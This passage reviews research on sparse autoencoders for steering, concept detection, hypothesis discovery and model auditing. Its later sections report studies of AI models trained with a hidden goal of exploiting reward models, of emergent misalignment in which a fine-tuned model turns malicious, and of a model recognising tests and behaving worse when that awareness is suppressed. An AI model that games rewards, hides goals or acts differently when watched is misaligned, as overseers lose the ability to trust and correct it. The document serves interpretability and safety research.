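The comparison with LoRA is less certain because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench study, which used other layers and concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags, and the easier labels that raised prompting's score might have raised LoRA's too. The judge's scores are also open to doubt, because it sometimes gave a concept score of zero to answers that clearly matched the label. A small group of Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, though the trial found no clear bias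 towards one method.

Part of the original appeal of SAEs was that they need no labels. Here the SAE still trains without labels, but finding a latent to steer with takes a large collection of tagged posts. With those posts, one can also compute a difference in means for "baseball" and steer with that. The paper does not compare the SAE with this method on the same posts, so it does not show whether the SAE adds anything once the labels exist.

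The procedure also searches all latents and all tags for the pairs that match best, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and has to use whatever latent the SAE has for it. Wu and colleagues had tested the user's situation in AxBench by using labelled data to choose a latent for each given concept, and steering did not improve. The two results are compatible if an SAE has good steering latents for some concepts and none for many others.

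The output score needs no labels, so it keeps more of the appeal of an unsupervised method. Jørgensen and Hansen see their own method as mainly useful for research, where steering can confirm that a latent's label describes what the latent does and not just a quirk of the dataset.

### Detection on SAEBench and on the 113 datasets

Newer designs have made less difference to detection. Researchers have scored many of them on SAEBench, a public benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues that measures reconstruction, interpretability, probing and several other properties of SAEs. The probing test has 36 yes-or-no tasks from eight datasets, on matters such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news article. It averages each latent over the tokens of a text, selects latents by difference in means, and trains k-sparse SAE probes on their averages.

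Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, tried to improve the latents by transforming the activations first. In simplified notation, their "matched filter" SAE works like this:

z = Ax + a

fᵢ = max(uᵢ·z, 0) for the k best-matching latents, and 0 for the rest

x̂ = B(f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …) + b

Training adjusts the matrices A and B together with the directions uᵢ, which all have length 1. In an ordinary SAE, a latent can be selected as active because its encoder weights or its constant are large, even if its direction matches the activation poorly. This method selects latents only by how well their directions match the activation, and it uses the same direction for detection and reconstruction. In a second version, the team first removed the parts of the activation that least affect the model's final layer, keeping 1,536 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

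Both versions beat the existing SAEs on SAEBench's probing test, at both layers the team tried in its main experiments. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, they were only marginally better. In a comparison of larger SAEs with about 40 active latents per token (the L0), an existing Matryoshka SAE matched them at one layer and beat them at the other. The matched filter SAE that did best on the 113 datasets was the least sparse one in the comparison, with an L0 of 320. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that a higher L0 gave better probes.

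Noroozi and colleagues write that "improved SAEs (including our own)" have answered the objections raised by the 113-dataset study. Their results do not support this, because they used only that study's standard setting. They did not test scarce data, wrong labels or unfamiliar text, the conditions in which SAE probes were supposed to be useful.

They also say that their SAE outperforms "dense activations" on SAEBench, but this baseline is much weaker than the dense probes of early 2025. Its classifier can use only k individual entries of the activation, to match the k latents, whereas an ordinary linear probe combines all of them. The result shows that a few latents are more informative than a few entries, but it doesn't test the SAE against an ordinary linear probe.

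The gains may be uneven because the tasks differ. SAEBench draws its 36 tasks from a handful of subjects, such as professions and programming languages, that affect the wording of a whole text. A single latent can detect such a subject fairly easily. The 113 datasets include logical inference, grammar and front-page headlines, which may not correspond to any small group of latents.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared SAEs with a proper dense probe. They trained small SAEs on eight language models and tested them on four standard classification tasks: the sentiment of film and Amazon reviews (one task each), the topic of news articles and the emotion in short texts. Every probe used activations averaged over up to 64 tokens, so neither method had the advantage of seeing more of the text. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent for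 four of the models.

| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

The dense probe won on all eight models, by 5 to 7 percentage points over 20 latents and 1 to 4 points over 100. The latents carried real information, since 20 random latents reached only 46% to 48%. The experiment had up to 2,000 training examples per class, which suits a dense probe, and the SAEs were trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, far fewer than most public SAEs are trained on. The experiment's main contribution is to repeat the earlier finding on models from five families, since most of the previous evidence had come from Gemma 2.

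The paper is mainly about a defect in how SAEs handle some models. In these models, a few entries of the activation become extremely large on certain tokens, so that up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. In three of the models, SAEs limited to 64 active latents used about 63 of them on such tokens to rebuild that direction. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

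This repair reduced the SAEs' error on the rest of the activation by up to a third, but it changed average detection accuracy with 20 latents by less than one percentage point on every model. The defect is unlikely to explain the losses of early 2025, because it is mild in the Gemma 2 models and barely affects the measured reconstruction of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

SAE classifiers have outperformed baselines in a few other studies, but with qualifications. Gallifant and colleagues used latents from every token but gave the baseline only one. Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better at detecting personal information, but not on English-only data, and Anthropic's biology classifier had its clearest advantage on translated and encoded prompts. Multilingual text may therefore favour latents, although the "living room" test in French had the opposite result.

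### SAEs with parts frozen at random values

All these studies compare SAEs by standard scores, and a score is only informative if a bad SAE would do worse on it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by crippling the SAE on purpose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained three kinds of restricted SAE alongside ordinary ones, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents each:

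- In the frozen-decoder SAE, every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's weights stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely determines what each latent responds to.

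The researchers compared the SAEs on reconstruction, auto-interpretation, probing with a single latent and an editing test called RAVEL. In RAVEL, the model processes a sentence about Paris, and the researchers replace the values of some latents with their values for Tokyo. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city, such as that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

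The table gives results from the main experiments. The second column shows what a useless method would score.

| Test | No skill | Ordinary | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Single-latent probing | 0.5 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
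| RAVEL | 0.5 | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

On RAVEL, an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it gets no credit for changing the intended fact and full credit for leaving the others unchanged.

The researchers conclude that the restricted SAEs match ordinary ones, so good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the random start still allows a direction of the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any perpendicular direction learned in training. Such a latent has a dot product of 0.6 with u, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space typically have one of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal, and its good results are weak evidence against the tests.

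The stricter controls are more informative, but only if they freeze the part of the SAE that the test depends on. Auto-interpretation and probing depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn, so the equal score in probing is not very surprising. With a frozen encoder, most latents were hard to interpret, which suggests that auto-interpretation does detect some effect of training. Probing detects less of it, since a latent with random encoder weights scored 0.65, a lead over guessing three-quarters as large as the ordinary SAE's.

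The likely reason is that the probing test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and with so many to choose from, some will correlate with the concept by chance. When a new design's main success is a higher probing score on SAEBench, testing a frozen version of the same design would show how much of the score comes from what the SAE has learned.

Reconstruction and RAVEL do depend on the decoder, and the frozen decoder did clearly worse on both. In RAVEL, its lead over a useless edit was at most about half that of the ordinary SAE. Still, it is striking that editing with random directions worked at all. The procedure trains a mask to decide which latents to replace, so much of this success may come from the search for useful combinations.

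*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also contains the synthetic test in which three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known concepts and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The concepts varied widely in frequency, and the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a related design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. The researchers attribute this to TopK's fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input.

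Kantamneni and colleagues had found no significant difference between TopK and the other designs when probing real activations, so the advantage may depend on the artificial data. The synthetic concepts also occur independently of each other, unlike those in real text. The failure on rare concepts is more worrying for detection, because a sparse probe has no suitable latent to use if the SAE didn't learn one for the concept. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

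A related control trains the SAE as usual, but on an untrained language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues whose title gives the result, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but it still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE could find latents for particular words that a person could easily describe. A clear description of a latent may therefore reflect a pattern in the text without showing that the model learned or uses that pattern.

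Reconstruction scores are especially misleading in models where a single direction accounts for most of the variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the reported unexplained share.

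They also checked whether training again from a different random start finds the same latents. They ranked the latents by how much worse the model's predictions get when each one is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Many of the supposedly important latents jointly rebuild the dominant direction, which each run divides up differently.

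This affects steering because researchers often use such rankings to choose which latents to edit. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. On Pythia-1.4B, the edits never succeeded with the original ranking, but leaving out the latents aligned with the dominant direction raised the success rate to 31.9%. On Gemma-2-2B, where the direction is less dominant, the rate was about 64% with either ranking.

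## Using SAEs to find what nobody had labelled

Nearly every test so far began with a concept that researchers had already named. These tests give little evidence about whether SAEs can find concepts nobody has thought to look for.

Peng and colleagues made this distinction the basis of a general position on SAEs. They first called their June 2025 paper "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". The version published at ICML 2026 drops the advice against using SAEs on known concepts from its title and mentions increasingly positive results on known concepts too.

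### The argument for discovery

By an unknown concept, Peng and colleagues mean one that a researcher could not have specified in advance as the answer to a question. The concept itself can be familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, but an editor may not know that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The argument goes like this:

1. In the tasks where SAEs lost, the concept is an input. The researcher asks whether a text is about a basketball player, or tells the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge.
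2. In the tasks where SAEs did well, the concept is an output. The researcher asks what predicts clicks, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.
3. There are many good ways to act on a known concept, including probes and prompts.
4. Those methods do not produce a list of candidate concepts. An SAE does, and the list is short enough to search but varied enough to contain useful answers.
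5. Once a researcher has found a candidate, she can check it without the SAE, by having people or a language model label the texts for that concept. An unreliable latent makes a bad detector, but here the check will expose a false lead.

The last step catches false leads but not omissions. If the SAE has no latent for the concept that matters, the researcher has nothing to check and won't know she missed it. The synthetic test described earlier suggests that this is most likely with rare concepts.

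Step 4 is also less favourable to SAEs than it looks, because probes and steering prompts were never meant to list candidates. A language model can produce a list of hypotheses if it is given the same texts and asked what distinguishes the popular headlines from the others. This is the natural alternative to an SAE for discovery, and a fair comparison would give it at least as much money and time. Even a probe can sometimes be an alternative, since it could probably have exposed the fault that DeepMind found through the question-mark latent.

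### Hypotheses from labelled text

Much of the evidence comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, a paper with the same two lead researchers as the position paper. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from texts that each have an outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and the researchers train an SAE on these vectors. About a thousand latents are enough, because they only have to cover one dataset.
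2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until the number of remaining latents equals the number of hypotheses they want.
3. GPT-4o compares texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and describes the difference, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked". The researchers keep the most accurate of three descriptions.

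A latent may predict the outcome well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues derived a limit on this loss. Let Y be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let Z be 1 if the latent fires on a text, and Ẑ be 1 if the text fits the description. The separation score measures how much the average outcome differs between texts with and without the concept:

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

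S(Ẑ) has the same form, and the two scores can differ by only so much:

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

Precision and recall measure how closely the description matches the latent on which texts have the concept. The denominator is close to 1 if the concept is rare. If a latent has a separation of 0.2, and precision and recall are both 0.9, the description's separation is at least about 0.1. If they are only 0.8, the guarantee disappears. The significant hypotheses about headlines had separations of 0.09 to 0.26, so only very accurate descriptions could have a useful guarantee, and the test on new texts matters more than the guarantee does.

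For that test, Movva and colleagues used pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random, Yelp restaurant reviews, and speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini then labelled texts the methods had not used, and a hypothesis counted as a success if it was statistically significant in a regression that included all 20. The significance threshold was 0.05/20 = 0.0025, to allow for testing 20 hypotheses.

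The comparison included three other methods. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, prompts it for hypotheses and revises those hypotheses after mistakes. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name the network's units. BERTopic groups the texts by topic, and a language model names the groups. The table shows the number of significant hypotheses out of 20, and the cost and running time for the speeches.

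| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 | 18 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 | 905 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 | 3 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 | 575 |

The SAE clearly beat its competitors, even though Movva and colleagues let each one use up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own method. NLParam and HypoGeniC could still learn from only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches, because they have a language model label every training text. That limit does not explain the result for headlines, where the SAE's lead was largest, because every method could use all 8,800 training pairs. BERTopic cost less than the standard version of HypotheSAEs, but a version of HypotheSAEs that wrote only one description per latent cost $0.15 and still did better than BERTopic.

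The lead is smaller when all 20 hypotheses are used together to predict the outcome. On headlines the AUROC was 0.69 for HypotheSAEs and 0.66 for the best competitor, and on speeches it was 0.70 against 0.68. On reviews HypoGeniC was slightly ahead, explaining 78% of the variance in ratings to HypotheSAEs' 76%. Some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses merely restated the task, such as that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices. The SAE's main advantage was therefore that it found many distinct hypotheses, which raises the count of significant terms in a joint regression.

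The comparison was uneven in that HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, while GPT-4o wrote the SAE's descriptions. Movva and colleagues also justified their approach partly by noting that a language model could consider only a few examples at once. Newer models can read and reason over much more text, so the results of the same test might now be closer.

Earlier research on the same data had produced a list of 300 phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speakers. These phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from the SAE raised this to 0.74. Of those hypotheses, 28 remained significant alongside the phrases. The list could show that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, while the corresponding hypothesis was that they criticised those companies.

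Social scientists have started to adapt the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step so that a researcher can hold other variables constant. Otherwise, a latent for sushi might predict good reviews only because sushi restaurants in the data are expensive. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on a separate collection of text, so its latents are fixed before anyone looks at the data being studied. This makes it easier to test thousands of them without drawing false conclusions.

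### Comparing datasets and finding odd correlations

Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had helped write DeepMind's March 2025 post, later worked with Jiang, Sun and colleagues on *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses SAEs for discovery. They pass any text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the text. The text can come from another model, since they are studying the text and not the reader. They used an SAE from Goodfire with 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 had descriptions. Goodfire had removed many latents for harmful concepts, which may explain the gap and makes harmful behaviour harder to find with this SAE.

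Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of texts by finding the latents whose frequencies differed most. A language model then wrote new descriptions for the top 200 and summarised them in at most ten hypotheses. In the baselines, a language model read pairs of answers to the same prompt, listed the differences, and then summarised or grouped them. A separate judge checked how often each proposed property occurred.

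The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average. For example, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. When asked how many eggs had left a basket, it replied that the riddle mentioned only a carton. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming questions showed "structured thinking" 19 points more often.

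The language-model baselines did worse despite costing two to eight times as much. However, Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash to save money, and a stronger model might have proposed better differences. The cost comparison counts language-model tokens, so it leaves out the cost of training the SAE, which researchers have to pay if they can't download a suitable one.

The same team tested whether SAEs could find unexpected correlations. They hid ten texts in a collection of 990 ordinary ones and gave the hidden texts an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis. They scored each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information:

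NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts on which latent i fires, and p(i, j) is the share on which latents i and j both fire. If ten texts in 1,000 are in Croatian, and those ten are the only ones with many emojis, the score is 1. If ten other texts also have many emojis, the score is log 50 / log 100, or about 0.85. Two unrelated latents score about 0. The team kept high-scoring pairs whose descriptions had dissimilar meanings, to exclude expected pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

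This procedure recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. The task suits an SAE because a program can count every pair of latents, while a model reading a long document may easily overlook ten texts. But 61,521 latents form about 1.9 billion pairs, and a person still has to decide which of the surviving pairs are interesting, whereas in this test the researchers already knew what they had planted.

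They also found a correlation they had not planted. In 10,000 examples used to train the model Tulu-3, latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the answer. Many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes used it on programming questions of the same kind. The language-model baseline had missed the correlation.

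Tulu-3's developers already knew about the phrase, because they had asked the model that wrote the training data to include it. A program that counted repeated phrases would presumably have found it too, with almost no effort. Linking the phrase to problems with several parts and a character would have taken more work, as it did with the SAE.

Two other experiments are harder to classify as involving known or unknown concepts. In one, the team searched large collections for texts with a given property, which the user has to name in advance. For "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding search returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated "de la peur et". Across six datasets, the SAE generally matched or beat the baselines, although it did best on text similar to its training data. Combining it with the strongest baseline worked better than either alone.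 The users had no labelled examples for training an ordinary linear probe, so this result suggests that an SAE may be useful whenever labels are missing, even if the concept is known.

In the other, the team grouped solutions to school maths problems by style of reasoning. Embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time, even with an instruction to group by reasoning. The SAE separated solutions that used "first" and "then" from those that used "so" and "since". Its groups were new but less distinct than the ordinary embedding groups. A language model that saw only the group descriptions put 55% to 75% of the solutions back into the right SAE group, compared with over 90% for two of the three ordinary groups.

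### The auditing game

In these studies, researchers used SAEs to analyse text. Safety researchers are more interested in finding out what is wrong with a model. Anthropic tested this in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, where Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and had people look for it.

The model's goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models give higher scores to certain answers, such as recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these supposed flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents. Four teams who knew none of this had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using SAEs, tests of the model's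 behaviour and analysis of its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, without access to its weights or training data, and did not find the goal.

With an SAE, the auditors could see which latents were active while the model answered, then look up the training texts that activated those latents most strongly. For latents related to the hidden goal, these texts included the invented documents, which explicitly explained the supposed flaws.

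Semantic search led to the same kind of evidence. It ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, so an auditor who suspected something about the model's training could search for it without an SAE. The two methods therefore tied on this task, though the comparison was not controlled, because the teams had different people and combined several tools. SAEs could have an advantage when auditors have no suspicion to start from, because active latents can suggest where to look, while a search needs a query. However, both methods benefited from training documents that described the problem in plain English, and a real model might acquire a bad goal without any such documents.

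### Why bad advice makes a model malicious

Having a language model read a text does not reveal how another model produced it, so Peng and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's work on tracing a model's internal steps. The model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Experiments that changed the activations supported this. A probe for "rabbit" might also have detected the plan, but only if someone had already suspected it and trained the probe. Peng and colleagues report no comparison with another way of finding the plan.

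OpenAI used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment. Other researchers had discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it became malicious in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

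To find out why, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o and narrowed the latents down in stages:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They took 1,000 latents from the ranking and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether this made the model malicious.
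3. They adjusted the strength for the most promising latents so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect.
4. They read the texts on which these ten latents fired most strongly.

The most effective latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give such advice, along with the rest of their behaviour.

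The latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or bad health advice, while the standard test detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues write that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods of studying representations, but they give no measurements of this. The difference between the two models' average activations would also have given them a direction to steer with. That direction would not have come with texts suggesting its meaning, but a researcher could have looked for some by running it over ordinary text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probe.

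The researchers also rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, and its chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT". Reading that reasoning would have suggested a similar explanation with much less work. This wasn't possible in the main experiments because GPT-4o does not write out such reasoning before it answers.

The case was also easier than most audits. The researchers already knew about the bad behaviour, had prompts that brought it out and could compare the model with an almost identical earlier version. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to inspect. But the researchers needed the known behaviour to tell which of those latents caused it.

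Some latents rank higher simply because the fine-tuned model talks more about cars or medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so changes that come from the subject cancel out. The study keeps the 200 latents with the largest increase in each field and gives priority to those that appear in several fields, but people still make the final selection.

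### Audits before release

Anthropic has used related methods to examine models before release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a white-box investigation, which looks at the model's internals. Parts of the investigation cover how the model's representations changed during training and whether it recognised that it was being tested.

Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the main finding. Some internal representations became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, apparently because the scenario seemed artificial. Suppressing them made the model much less likely to say that it was being tested and sometimes increased misaligned behaviour. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

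Anthropic did try other methods here. The same investigation used logit diff amplification, which needs no SAE. It exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model:

amplified score = later score + α × (later score − earlier score)

The two versions give these scores to each possible next token. If training has made some behaviour slightly more likely, a large α makes it much more likely, so auditors can see it in fewer samples. A vector from contrasting prompts had worked at least as well as SAEs for suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

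A person reading the transcripts could also have noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, because it often said so. Looking inside the model added evidence that this recognition affected its behaviour even when it didn't mention being tested. This is useful, but it does not show that an SAE was needed to discover the problem.

Anthropic used SAEs for more routine work in its 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of the system card, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had descriptions such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training. The system used latents associated with reward hacking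 (getting a high score by cheating), deception, awareness of being tested, and distress.

Finding transcripts that contain a named concept is a detection task, and linear probes had usually beaten SAEs at detection. The summary includes no comparison with probes, or with a language model reading the same transcripts. Latents may still have had a practical advantage, since a probe for each concept would have required labelled examples, and real cases of deception or distress in a new model may be hard to collect. This is an easier version of the problem Marks had in mind when he argued for overseeing models without labels, because here people could read the flagged transcripts and judge them.
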